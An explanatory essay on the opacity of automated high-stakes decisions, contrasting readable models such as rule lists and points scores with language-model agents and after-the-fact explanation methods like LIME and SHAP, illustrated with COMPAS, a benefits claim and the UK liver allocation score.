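# Why the Decisions of AI Agents Are Hard to Inspect When the Moral Stakes Are High

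## What makes an automated decision opaque

Courts, welfare agencies, immigration departments, hospitals and armed forces use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. Such a system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reached its result, so the same system can be opaque to some people and not to others. For example, a defendant may be unable to find out how a formula produced his score, even though the statistician who built the formula understands it. Transparency also depends on the audience, because a system is transparent to a particular audience when that audience can get true and usable information about how the decisions are made.

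Automated decisions range from trivial to very serious. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists examples that start with a restaurant recommendation, continue with a donor organ going to another patient, and end with "bail is denied" and "target identified and engaged". Decisions about parole, welfare benefits, asylum and emergency triage are also very serious.

These decisions are moral because they set people's interests against each other. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, describe moral decision-making as weighing competing values, with trade-offs between individuals, groups and society. Detention before trial may protect a possible victim, but it takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Giving a liver to one patient means that another must go without it. Often, nothing that happens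 later shows whether the decision was right. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what he would have done if released, and even a perfect forecast of his conduct would not settle how much risk justifies detaining him. Anyone who wants to check the decision therefore has to examine how the judge or the system reached it.

People who ask why a decision was made usually want reasons that justify it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that a customer whose credit application fails wants this kind of justification, and that an account of what caused the output would not satisfy her. People demand justification more as the stakes rise, and written rules require it in legal decisions and safety-critical work.

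Agencies have ordinary reasons to automate decisions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built and tested a language-model tool with Colorado's labor department. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), they cite an estimate that 44% of denials of federal food assistance are wrong, and describe a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on which official gets the file than on the facts in it. But a model that Michigan deployed in 2013 to find unemployment fraud led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

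### Three kinds of system

The label "AI" covers very different decision procedures (ways of turning the facts of a case into a decision). *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five classes according to what officials, citizens and auditors can do with them. Three broader classes are enough to discuss who can inspect what: written formulas, trained predictive models and language-model agents.

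With a written formula, people choose the rules and programmers put them into code. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and their failures have typically come from wrongly coded rules. Every rule is readable, but the system as a whole can still be hard to understand because thousands of rules may intersect and a rule's wording may not reveal its effect. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave even though it never mentions sex.

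A trained predictive model gets its rules from past cases. Its developers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. Auditors can interpret some of these models by inspecting their weights. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for example, which scores families in one Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, uses logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum. Other models are opaque, such as the résumé screener that Amazon trained on ten years of applications. Amazon scrapped it after it had learned to mark down mentions of women's colleges, a bias that an auditor could not have traced to any single rule.

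COMPAS, the best-known predictive score in American courts, is a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the likelihood of further crimes from one to ten. Its owner, Equivant, treats the calculation as a trade secret. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes how a Wisconsin judge cited the scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, although neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had produced them.

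A language-model agent is built around a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It works through a task in steps, reading documents, calling other programs as tools and acting on the results. The deployer is the court, agency, hospital or company that uses the system. It has rarely trained the underlying model itself, and it cannot inspect the data that the outside company used for training.

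Public bodies have so far varied in how much work they give language models. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes a tool built on the Claude model that answers caseworkers' policy questions, with sources, and leaves eligibility decisions to the caseworkers. In Michigan, staff use an AI case-reading tool to check food-assistance cases line by line before benefits are paid, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), which does not specify the type of model. In Britain, the Home Office uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search country policy. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents both as aids.

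Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* sets out a plan for several agents to handle a claim from intake through the eligibility decision to payment. Ho, Martin and colleagues quote an American state agency as saying that its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If this is accurate, nobody at the agency wrote the procedure the system now applies.

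### Where the opacity comes from

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity, and much of the later literature builds on it. The first is secrecy, where a company or state body knows how the system works but does not disclose it. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people could not read the code or the weights even if they had them. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models, where even an expert with full access cannot follow how many small weights combine into one result.

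Chesterman makes nearly the same distinctions and asks what the law can do about each kind of opacity. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and it can call an expert to explain a complicated system. Neither step is enough for systems he calls "naturally" opaque. For these he sees three options: find a new form of explanation, accept that certain machine decisions will have none, or prohibit machines from making them. Removing one obstacle can also leave another in place. If a court had ordered disclosure of the COMPAS calculation, Loomis would still have needed a statistician to explain it. A claimant challenging a language-model agent's decision may face all three obstacles.

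*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) draws a distinction that does not map onto Burrell's. A system is opaque in practice to people who could understand it if they had more skill or time, and opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. Even a competent engineer may find a system opaque in practice, because it has too many connections to trace or because the vendor retrains the model before the review is finished. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Müller uses "deep opacity" only for cases that no expert could understand even if the builders had made their best efforts.

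Calling a neural network opaque "in principle" is a strong claim, because whoever runs one can print out every weight and every number it computes. They lack a translation of those numbers into terms a person can use, and whether research can supply one is a factual question whose answer changes over time. In an older definition that Müller quotes, Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a given person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later tied opacity to whether the person can access and survey the steps that justify the result. Under either definition, a system that is opaque today need not remain opaque.

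### A formula and a network

A small invented example shows what scale and complexity do to a reader. Suppose a court wants to decide which arrested people a judge should see before release, and uses three yes-or-no facts: whether the person missed a court date in the past two years (M), has another charge pending (P), and is under 23 (Y). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A written formula might be

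score = 2M + 3P + Y, with a hold at 5 or more.

A man of thirty with a missed date and a pending charge scores 2 + 3 = 5, and the court holds him. He can read the weights as reasons. The charge added three points and the missed date two, and without the missed date he would have gone home on a score of 3. If the court's file is wrong about that date, he knows which entry to attack. He can also argue that a pending charge, which nobody has proved, should not outweigh a missed hearing, and that is an argument about values. A formula of this kind is a readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. (Technical papers say "interpretable model".)

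A neural network places a layer of intermediate numbers, the hidden units, between the inputs and the score. Here is one with two hidden units, where "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero:

A = max(0, 2M + 2P − Y − 1)

B = max(0, M − 2P + 2Y)

score = 2A + B, again with a hold at 5 or more.

For the same man, A is 3 and B is 0. These values are the network's activations, which it computes for one particular input. His score is 6, and the court holds him. The table gives both scores for everyone who could come before the court.

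| Missed date | Pending charge | Under 23 | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | 6 |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | 5 |

The two systems hold exactly the same people. In the formula, being under 23 adds one point for everybody. In the network, its weight is −1 in one unit and +2 in the other, and its effect can't be read from either number. Youth adds two points for someone with a clean record, makes no difference for someone who has only missed a date, and subtracts two points for someone with only a pending charge and one point for someone with both marks. Unit B responds to a mixture of missed dates, youth and the absence of a pending charge, which no ordinary word describes.

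A patient reader can still understand this network by writing out its output for each of the eight combinations of inputs. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, there would be more than a billion combinations, and a language model has billions of weights and takes in whole documents. Simple models can also be too large to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a regression with thousands of variables easily exceeds what a person can hold in mind.

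### One claim, step by step

An agent produces a lot of text as it works, and a deployer can keep all of it, so an agent looks easier to inspect than the network above. An invented benefits claim shows how far this is true. The example is modeled on a system that the vendor Promise says it has put into service. *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, by Promise engineers Rachapudi and Knospe, describes a language model that reads the documents and applies the benefits program's rules, hard-coded software that does the arithmetic, and a human reviewer who validates the result.

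Joan Pruitt, who has two children, applies for help with her winter heating bill. The income limit for a household of three is $3,000 a month, and she earns $2,480. Her bank statement also shows two $300 transfers from her brother. The program counts regular support from relatives as income, but not loans.

The vendor or the agency wrote the agent's standing instructions, which identify the program, state which rules apply, and specify when to pass a case to a person. The log includes the full wording of these instructions but not the training that shaped how the model interprets a phrase like "regular support", because another company did that training earlier.

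Next the agent searches the agency's manual and Pruitt's file. It finds the paragraph on support from relatives but misses the one on family loans a few pages later. The log lists only the passages that the search returned, so a reader would have to know the manual to notice that the paragraph on loans is missing. The log also doesn't show how much each passage affected the decision.

The agent then sends two figures, 2,480 and 600, to the calculator, which returns 3,080 and a note that the household is $80 over the limit. The log is complete for this step, and anyone can redo the sum. Rachapudi and Knospe present this division of labor as protection against invented arithmetic, which it is. But the claim depended on whether the 600 belonged in the sum, and the calculator doesn't determine that.

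The choice should appear in the chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. In Pruitt's log, the model wrote that two transfers in one month indicate regular support, so they count as income. She could dispute that reason, but the log cannot show that it is faithful, meaning that it actually led to the result. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a system's explanation of its decision may not reflect the basis of that decision and may persuade people anyway. The log normally doesn't include the activations that produced the model's stated reason, and few readers could use them if it did.

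The decision is a denial because income is over the limit. The log records the outcome, the time and perhaps the model version, but not whether a second run on the same file would have ended the same way. Rachapudi and Knospe write that their agent applies the rules identically every time, which a record of one run can neither confirm nor refute. Their agent also routes borderline cases to full human review. Whether $80 over the limit is borderline depends on how the agent interprets the two transfers, so the same unexplained judgment may also determine how closely a person reviews the case.

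The human sign-off comes last. The log shows the reviewer's name, the time and the approval, but not what she looked at. In a military example from Wood and Rebera, a recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and stops the error. He could catch it because he had independent evidence to check. Pruitt's reviewer can also check independently, using the bank statement and a telephone. If she reads only the agent's summary, her approval adds her name to the decision but doesn't test it. A deployer can record more about the review. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues recorded how many seconds each official spent on a decision and what edits each made to the model's drafts.

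### Who needs to see what

Pruitt is the decision-subject, the person about whom the system decides, and she needs only one line of that log, showing that the agency counted $600 from her brother as income. She could then send a letter from him saying the money was a loan. Otherwise she knows only that she earns less than the limit and that the agency refused her. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a study of California's food-assistance program, argues that people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision that nobody can explain. It also argues that most applicants do not know the eligibility rules well enough to judge an explanation, so they will not notice when a clear one misstates the law.

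Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview but never see the AI-written summary that the decision-maker reads.

Deployers want to know which cases the system gets wrong and whether the vendor's latest update has changed that. Rystrøm and colleagues say deployers may be tempted to rely on the vendor's general test scores instead of testing locally. They cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

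An auditor reviewing many cases can study the weights of a readable model. With an opaque model, the main method is to vary the inputs and watch the outputs, which requires access to the running system. Audits are already part of older procedures such as American unemployment insurance, where, Magesh and colleagues explain, federal and state teams review the reasoning and result of a random sample of determinations each quarter. Open Rights Group, which wants AI out of immigration decisions altogether, found in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, about 22%, whereas the pilot had found 9% inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how comparable the two rates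 are.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) traces how American judges, unable to redo an agency's science, came to review its record instead. Since a 1971 Supreme Court case, they have asked whether the agency considered all the relevant factors without a clear error of judgment. A later case added that the agency must give adequate reasons for a change of course. Chesterman notes that on appeal, a higher court looks for mistakes in the reasons the decision-maker disclosed. Pruitt's log would be a long record by those standards, but on the one point in dispute it would contain only a single sentence that nobody at the agency wrote.

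Citizens and their representatives need to know that a system exists, what instructions it runs on and how often it fails, though they have no business seeing Pruitt's bank statement. The British government keeps a public register of algorithms for this purpose, but neither asylum tool is on it. Open Rights Group spent six months piecing together its account from ministers' answers and letters and six responses to freedom-of-information requests, and the Home Office still refused to release the prompts.

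## The case for using only models a person can read

A court or agency could avoid much of this trouble by refusing to deploy any model that people cannot follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She proposes a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand.

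Rudin's mandate would hold a company accountable for selling an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one existed. She suggests that the sale could even count as false advertising. Her weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately readable models do the same job. The seller would then have to try building a readable model, and the buyer could judge whether the opacity was justified. Neither rule bans black boxes outright. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task may need one, but she had not found such a task in her own work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit. She and the law professor Brandon Garrett later presented the argument to lawyers in *A Right to a Glass Box*, which Duke Law lists as a 2024 article in the *Cornell Law Review*.

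### How to read a readable model

Rudin declines to give one definition of readability for every field. Builders make a model readable by restricting its form, for example by requiring the predicted risk to rise with the number of past offenses. For data in tables, the most useful restriction is often a limit on the model's size, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

Points scores are the oldest form of readable model. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole that added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin prints a modern example, which a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. It predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts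 a point from anyone aged 40 or over. A table converts the total into a risk, from 11.9% at −1 to 95.3% at 4. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. Each further point multiplies his odds of arrest by about 2.7.

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. The reader follows one path from top to bottom. This is easy with five questions but practically impossible with 200.

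An additive model uses a separate curve to convert each input into points, then adds the points, so the effect of being a year older can vary with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conjecture that COMPAS, the commercial score used on Eric Loomis, has this form. They estimate from Florida records that its raw score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. If they are right, being a year older lowers the score more than twice as much at 25 as at 55. The vendor's documentation describes an effect that is the same at every age, and outsiders cannot check which description is correct.

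A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the reader stops at the first one that fits. Rudin's main example is a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs.

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
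3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Marcus Hale, an invented defendant, turned 24 last month and has three prior offenses. Line 1 does not apply because he is over 20. His record fits line 2, but he is a month too old. Line 3 does not apply because it requires more than three offenses. He therefore falls under line 4, which predicts no arrest.

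Hale's lawyer can also see how close he came to a different prediction. If a clerk had counted one old case twice, his record would have shown four offenses and line 3 would have applied to him. Two months ago, when he was 23, line 2 would have applied to him on the same record. Turning 24 did not make him safer, so a prosecutor could fairly ask the judge to give the prediction little weight.

Line 1 is open to a different objection, because it predicts arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record but not for a woman of 19 with the same record. Loomis tried to argue that COMPAS had unlawfully counted his being male against him. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains that the vendor, then called Northpointe, would not reveal how COMPAS weighted sex. Anyone who reads line 1 of the rule list can begin the same argument against it.

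### What a reader can catch

Rudin's central point is that a readable model is its own explanation. The four lines that Hale's lawyer read are the calculation itself. An after-the-fact explanation is a second model that approximates the original, and if it is simpler than the original, it must sometimes be wrong.

A reader can also see what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. She and her colleagues found a man in the Florida data who was charged with kidnapping, had no prior crimes and received the lowest possible risk score. A judge reading the rule list would notice that it omits the charge, and could weigh the charge separately.

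Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 75% of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms for a model with three inputs.

Glenn Rodríguez's case shows how one wrong answer on a form can affect a parole decision. He went to prison in New York at sixteen for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board denied him parole in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rodríguez found that the official who filled in his COMPAS form had ticked "yes" for question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues.

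Rodríguez could see the error but could not show that it mattered, because nobody outside the company knew how much question 19 counted. He compared forms with other prisoners and found one whose score had fallen from 8 to 1 after his answer to question 19 was changed from "yes" to "no". According to Washington Monthly, the prison's rehabilitation coordinator then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody reran the score. In January 2017 he went back before the board with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

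Rudin and colleagues conclude from this case that people need to see the formula as well as their inputs. That seems right but incomplete. With a published formula, Rodríguez could have redone the sum on the day he saw the form. But by September 2016 he had persuaded the responsible official without it, and the prison still did nothing. Publishing the formula also would not have changed question 19, which depends on an official's opinion.

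Errors also go unnoticed in simple scoring systems. Rudin and colleagues report that in California somebody entered a much shorter criminal history into one than the defendant actually had. The court released him before trial and he murdered a bystander. A defendant who gains from a mistake has no reason to report it, so somebody else has to check for errors.

Another drawback of short models is that they leave out much of what a person has done. A model based on age and a count of offenses includes nothing about the dogs Rodríguez trained or the college classes he took. Rudin would answer that officials can see the omission and correct for it, but this works only while they are free to do so. ProPublica, an American news organization, reports that a new Louisiana law gives much of the parole board's power to a score called TIGER, which leaves out prisoners' efforts at rehabilitation and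 relies on facts they cannot change. Publishing every weight in such a score would not help a prisoner who had spent ten years improving himself.

Rudin argues that courts keep buying long models, even though short ones do so well, because companies can profit from them. A company can license COMPAS, but nobody could charge much for a four-line model that a judge can memorize. The company also suffers little when the model makes a mistake, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped answer. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. Of the obstacles she discusses, profit is the only one she thinks requires policy to overcome.

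### Why good short models are hard to build

The Broward County list looks like something an experienced bail officer could write down over lunch. Finding it was a hard mathematical problem. CORELS looks for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each additional rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, or ten fewer mistakes per thousand cases.

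The best list is hard to find because there are so many possible lists. With 100 candidate conditions, there are nearly a million ways to choose and order three of them, and more than 60 billion billion ways to choose and order ten. Older methods avoid this problem by adding one condition at a time and then pruning, but Rudin says they can end up with 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS instead uses theorems to discard huge groups of lists without examining them. If a list's opening rules already make more mistakes than the best complete list found so far, CORELS can discard every list that begins with those rules. Later rules can't correct the mistakes because they apply only to people the opening rules didn't cover. For the Broward County data, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute.

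Points scores are hard to build for a similar reason. The points must be whole numbers, and rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to spoil its accuracy. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand, adding and removing questions, before using RiskSLIM.

Someone who knows the field must also decide what the inputs should be. Rudin came to this subject through a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On the same fixed data, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team read its models, noticed false assumptions about the data, and rebuilt the inputs. Rudin argues that in such projects, readability makes the final model more accurate. This work takes analysts with time and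 training, and she concedes that many organizations have none.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin expects short, accurate models to exist because datasets are finite, without claiming that the world is simple. A finite dataset can rarely single out one best model, and often many different models predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains some simple models.

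This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin says she "suspects" that large sets of similarly accurate models are common in practice, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. The argument is weaker where one type of model clearly beats the others, as with images and speech.

The choice among models of nearly equal accuracy also matters to defendants. Suppose another list for Broward County extended line 2 to age 24 and made as many mistakes overall. It would predict arrest for Hale. The county could not use accuracy to choose between the lists, yet the choice may decide whether he goes home. Rudin sees having many such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the version they find most sensible, or drop an input they object to, without losing accuracy. She notes that not everyone in her field agrees.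 If the models are readable, the county can at least compare them and give a reason for its choice, whereas with a black box the choice may depend on an accident of training that nobody noticed.

### The British liver score

A person can read a formula without knowing how it will affect a population. Rudin and colleagues tested the simplest rule they could think of, which predicts arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. In Broward County, it wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. The rule does not use race, but the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The researchers say this shows how much easier it is to debate a transparent rule, but they still needed the county's records to find the effect.

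A much more serious case is in Britain, where NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018. When a liver becomes available, a computer estimates how long each compatible patient would survive over the next five years with that liver and without a transplant, and subtracts the second estimate from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that the estimates come from interpretable regression models, but that with 28 inputs the full calculation is too complex for doctors or patients to do in their heads.

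The score counts only five years of survival, so a woman of 30 who might gain four decades from a new liver is credited with five years at most. Nearly everyone who has a transplant is predicted to live for about four and a half of those five years, so the ranking depends almost entirely on who would die soonest without one. Among patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, the median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. The older patients' predicted benefit was therefore nearly twice as large, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

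Reading the coefficients would not have made this obvious. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, lists a hazard ratio of 0.85 for age in the model then used for waiting-list survival without cancer. Taken alone, this would mean that older patients are less likely to die while waiting, the reverse of what the score predicts in practice. The statisticians warn against interpreting such a figure alone when the same input also appears in combination with others.

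The cap itself was easy to understand. In 2015 a patient group told officials that counting only five years would underestimate what younger people stood to gain. The designers kept the cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

The consequences took years to get attention, and officials dealt with another fault first. The score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, and for its first three years people with cancer rarely received livers through it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* dates the updated estimates to October 2022, but the five-year limit stayed. In August 2023 the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap had been around 40 days before 2018,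 according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* (2023).

That November the *Financial Times* told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had learned by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues recount that when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She worked out how the score treated her from a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. In April 2025 a group of patient charities was still asking for a review of the age weighting and saying that the weights were unclear (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). An official review has since finished, about ten years after the patient group's warning, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* says its results are moving to implementation.

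NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by citing follow-up studies, which found that it saves more lives than the one it replaced. The agency also rejects the claim that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 did, and another 285 received livers by other routes. Giving priority to whoever is closest to death is a respectable principle, but the agency had announced a different one, which was to give each liver to the patient who would benefit most.

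Rudin could reply that this is not a fair test of her position, because several regressions with 28 inputs and interacting terms are not readable by her standard. That reply accounts for the cancer problem, which Narayanan and colleagues say was not obvious from the coefficients and came to light only through simulated patients. It does not account for the age problem, because a three-line rule list trained on five-year survival would also give no weight to a young patient's later decades. The designers chose the wrong thing to predict, and a readable model can have the same fault. The Broward County list has a similar weakness, since it predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

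### Readability for an agent that reads documents

Most of Rudin's examples start from a table of facts, but the agent that refused Joan Pruitt's heating claim started from a bank statement and a manual. It also relied on a language model, which can't be printed in a form short enough for a person to read. Rudin's work suggests two ways to proceed.

One example comes from image recognition, where a list of rules about pixels would make no sense. Rudin's colleagues built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network matches its head and throat to stored examples and adds up the similarities. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, and the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A benefits agent built this way would cite earlier claims and base its decision on their resemblance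 to the new one. A caseworker could then say that Pruitt's transfers look nothing like the ones in the earlier file. She still would not know why the network had scored the two as similar, because it learned its measure of similarity from data.

The other way is to turn free text into a few meaningful inputs and give those to a sparse model, as Rudin's team did with repair tickets in New York. An agency could have a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each file, then apply written rules to the answers to reach a decision. The rulebook could be long, because each refusal needs only one clause to justify it. Rudin notes that a loan model may contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, but the applicant only has to see one that applies to her.

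In Pruitt's case the question would be whether her brother's money was regular support. If the model's answer is "yes", the rule adds $600 and she is over the limit. The rule is readable, but the "yes" is as unexplained as the tick against question 19 on Rodríguez's form. Pruitt would still be better off, because the disputed judgment is now on one line of the record. Her reviewer can answer the same question from the bank statement before seeing the model's answer.

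The agency would also lose the benefit of an agent that can look beyond the list of questions. Such an agent might notice a monthly repayment to the brother, which would suggest a loan, even if no question on the list covers repayments. An agency could test whether this freedom produces enough correct decisions to justify the opacity by running both arrangements on the same old claims. Rudin's weaker rule would require it to publish the result.

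## The case for explaining complex models after the fact

Many people who build predictive models think a bank or hospital should use whichever model predicts best, even if it is complicated, and then add a separate method to explain its individual decisions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree with Rudin that a simple model is its own best explanation. But they hold that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to understand, so users of those models need a simpler model that approximates the original.

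Explaining models after the fact is practical because one explanation method can serve many models. A hospital can replace its model without changing how it explains decisions, or compare two vendors' models in the same terms. Defenders can also say that a judge explains her own decision after the fact. Müller observes that people are not very good at explaining themselves, and cites an argument that demanding more of machines is a double standard.

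Explanations can also expose a bad model that has passed its tests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to sort internet messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. Their explanation method showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a fresh set of web pages the program was right only 57.3% of the time, not much better than chance. A second version, trained after many of the misleading words were removed, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first version, but crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the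 second after seeing explanations from both.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

The method in that experiment, LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a message or graying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, usually with a limit on the number of inputs, and counts the copies that most resemble the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' illustrations, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

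Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, π gives the weight of each altered copy, L measures how badly g matches f on those copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, like the one CORELS adds for each extra rule.

The small neural network in the earlier court example gives a feel for this. It scored a man of thirty with a missed court date and a pending charge at 6. Without the missed date he would have scored 2, without the pending charge 3, and if he had been under 23 he would have scored 5. One weighted sum fits all four scores exactly:

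score = −1 + 4M + 3P − Y

His lawyer can see from the sum that the missed date added four points and the charge three, and these weights are correct for people who differ from him in only one fact. The sum and the network also lead to exactly the same people being held. But the sum gives the wrong score for the other four combinations of facts, and it makes youth appear to count in everyone's favor, although the network counts it against a person with a clean record.

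The weights also depend on how wide a neighborhood LIME uses around the case. If all eight combinations count equally, the best-fitting sum gives the missed date 3.25 points and the pending charge only 1.25, less than half its earlier weight. Nothing about the man determines the right width, so the developer has to choose it. Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME for leaving such choices to rules of thumb.

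Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten inputs for any one case, so they knew which inputs mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But those models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which people can often read without LIME. The researchers also concede that if a model's behavior changes sharply even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the user the result.

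### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i also becomes known.

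Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income and debt record to score the risk that she will not repay. Her score is 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with her debt record alone and 0.9 with both. The two facts can be added in either order, and each order gets a weight of one half.

| Order | Income adds | Debt record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
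| Debt record first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Income gets 0.4 and the debt record gets 0.3. Added to the starting value of 0.2, these shares give her score of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee require the shares to add up in this way. They also require that a missing input get nothing, and that an input not lose credit when a change to the model makes it matter more. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

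Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results. The share it assigns to each input therefore depends partly on whose records it uses. Calculating that share exactly also requires considering every possible set of the other inputs. With thirty inputs, there are more than 500 million such sets for each one, so the software works from samples.

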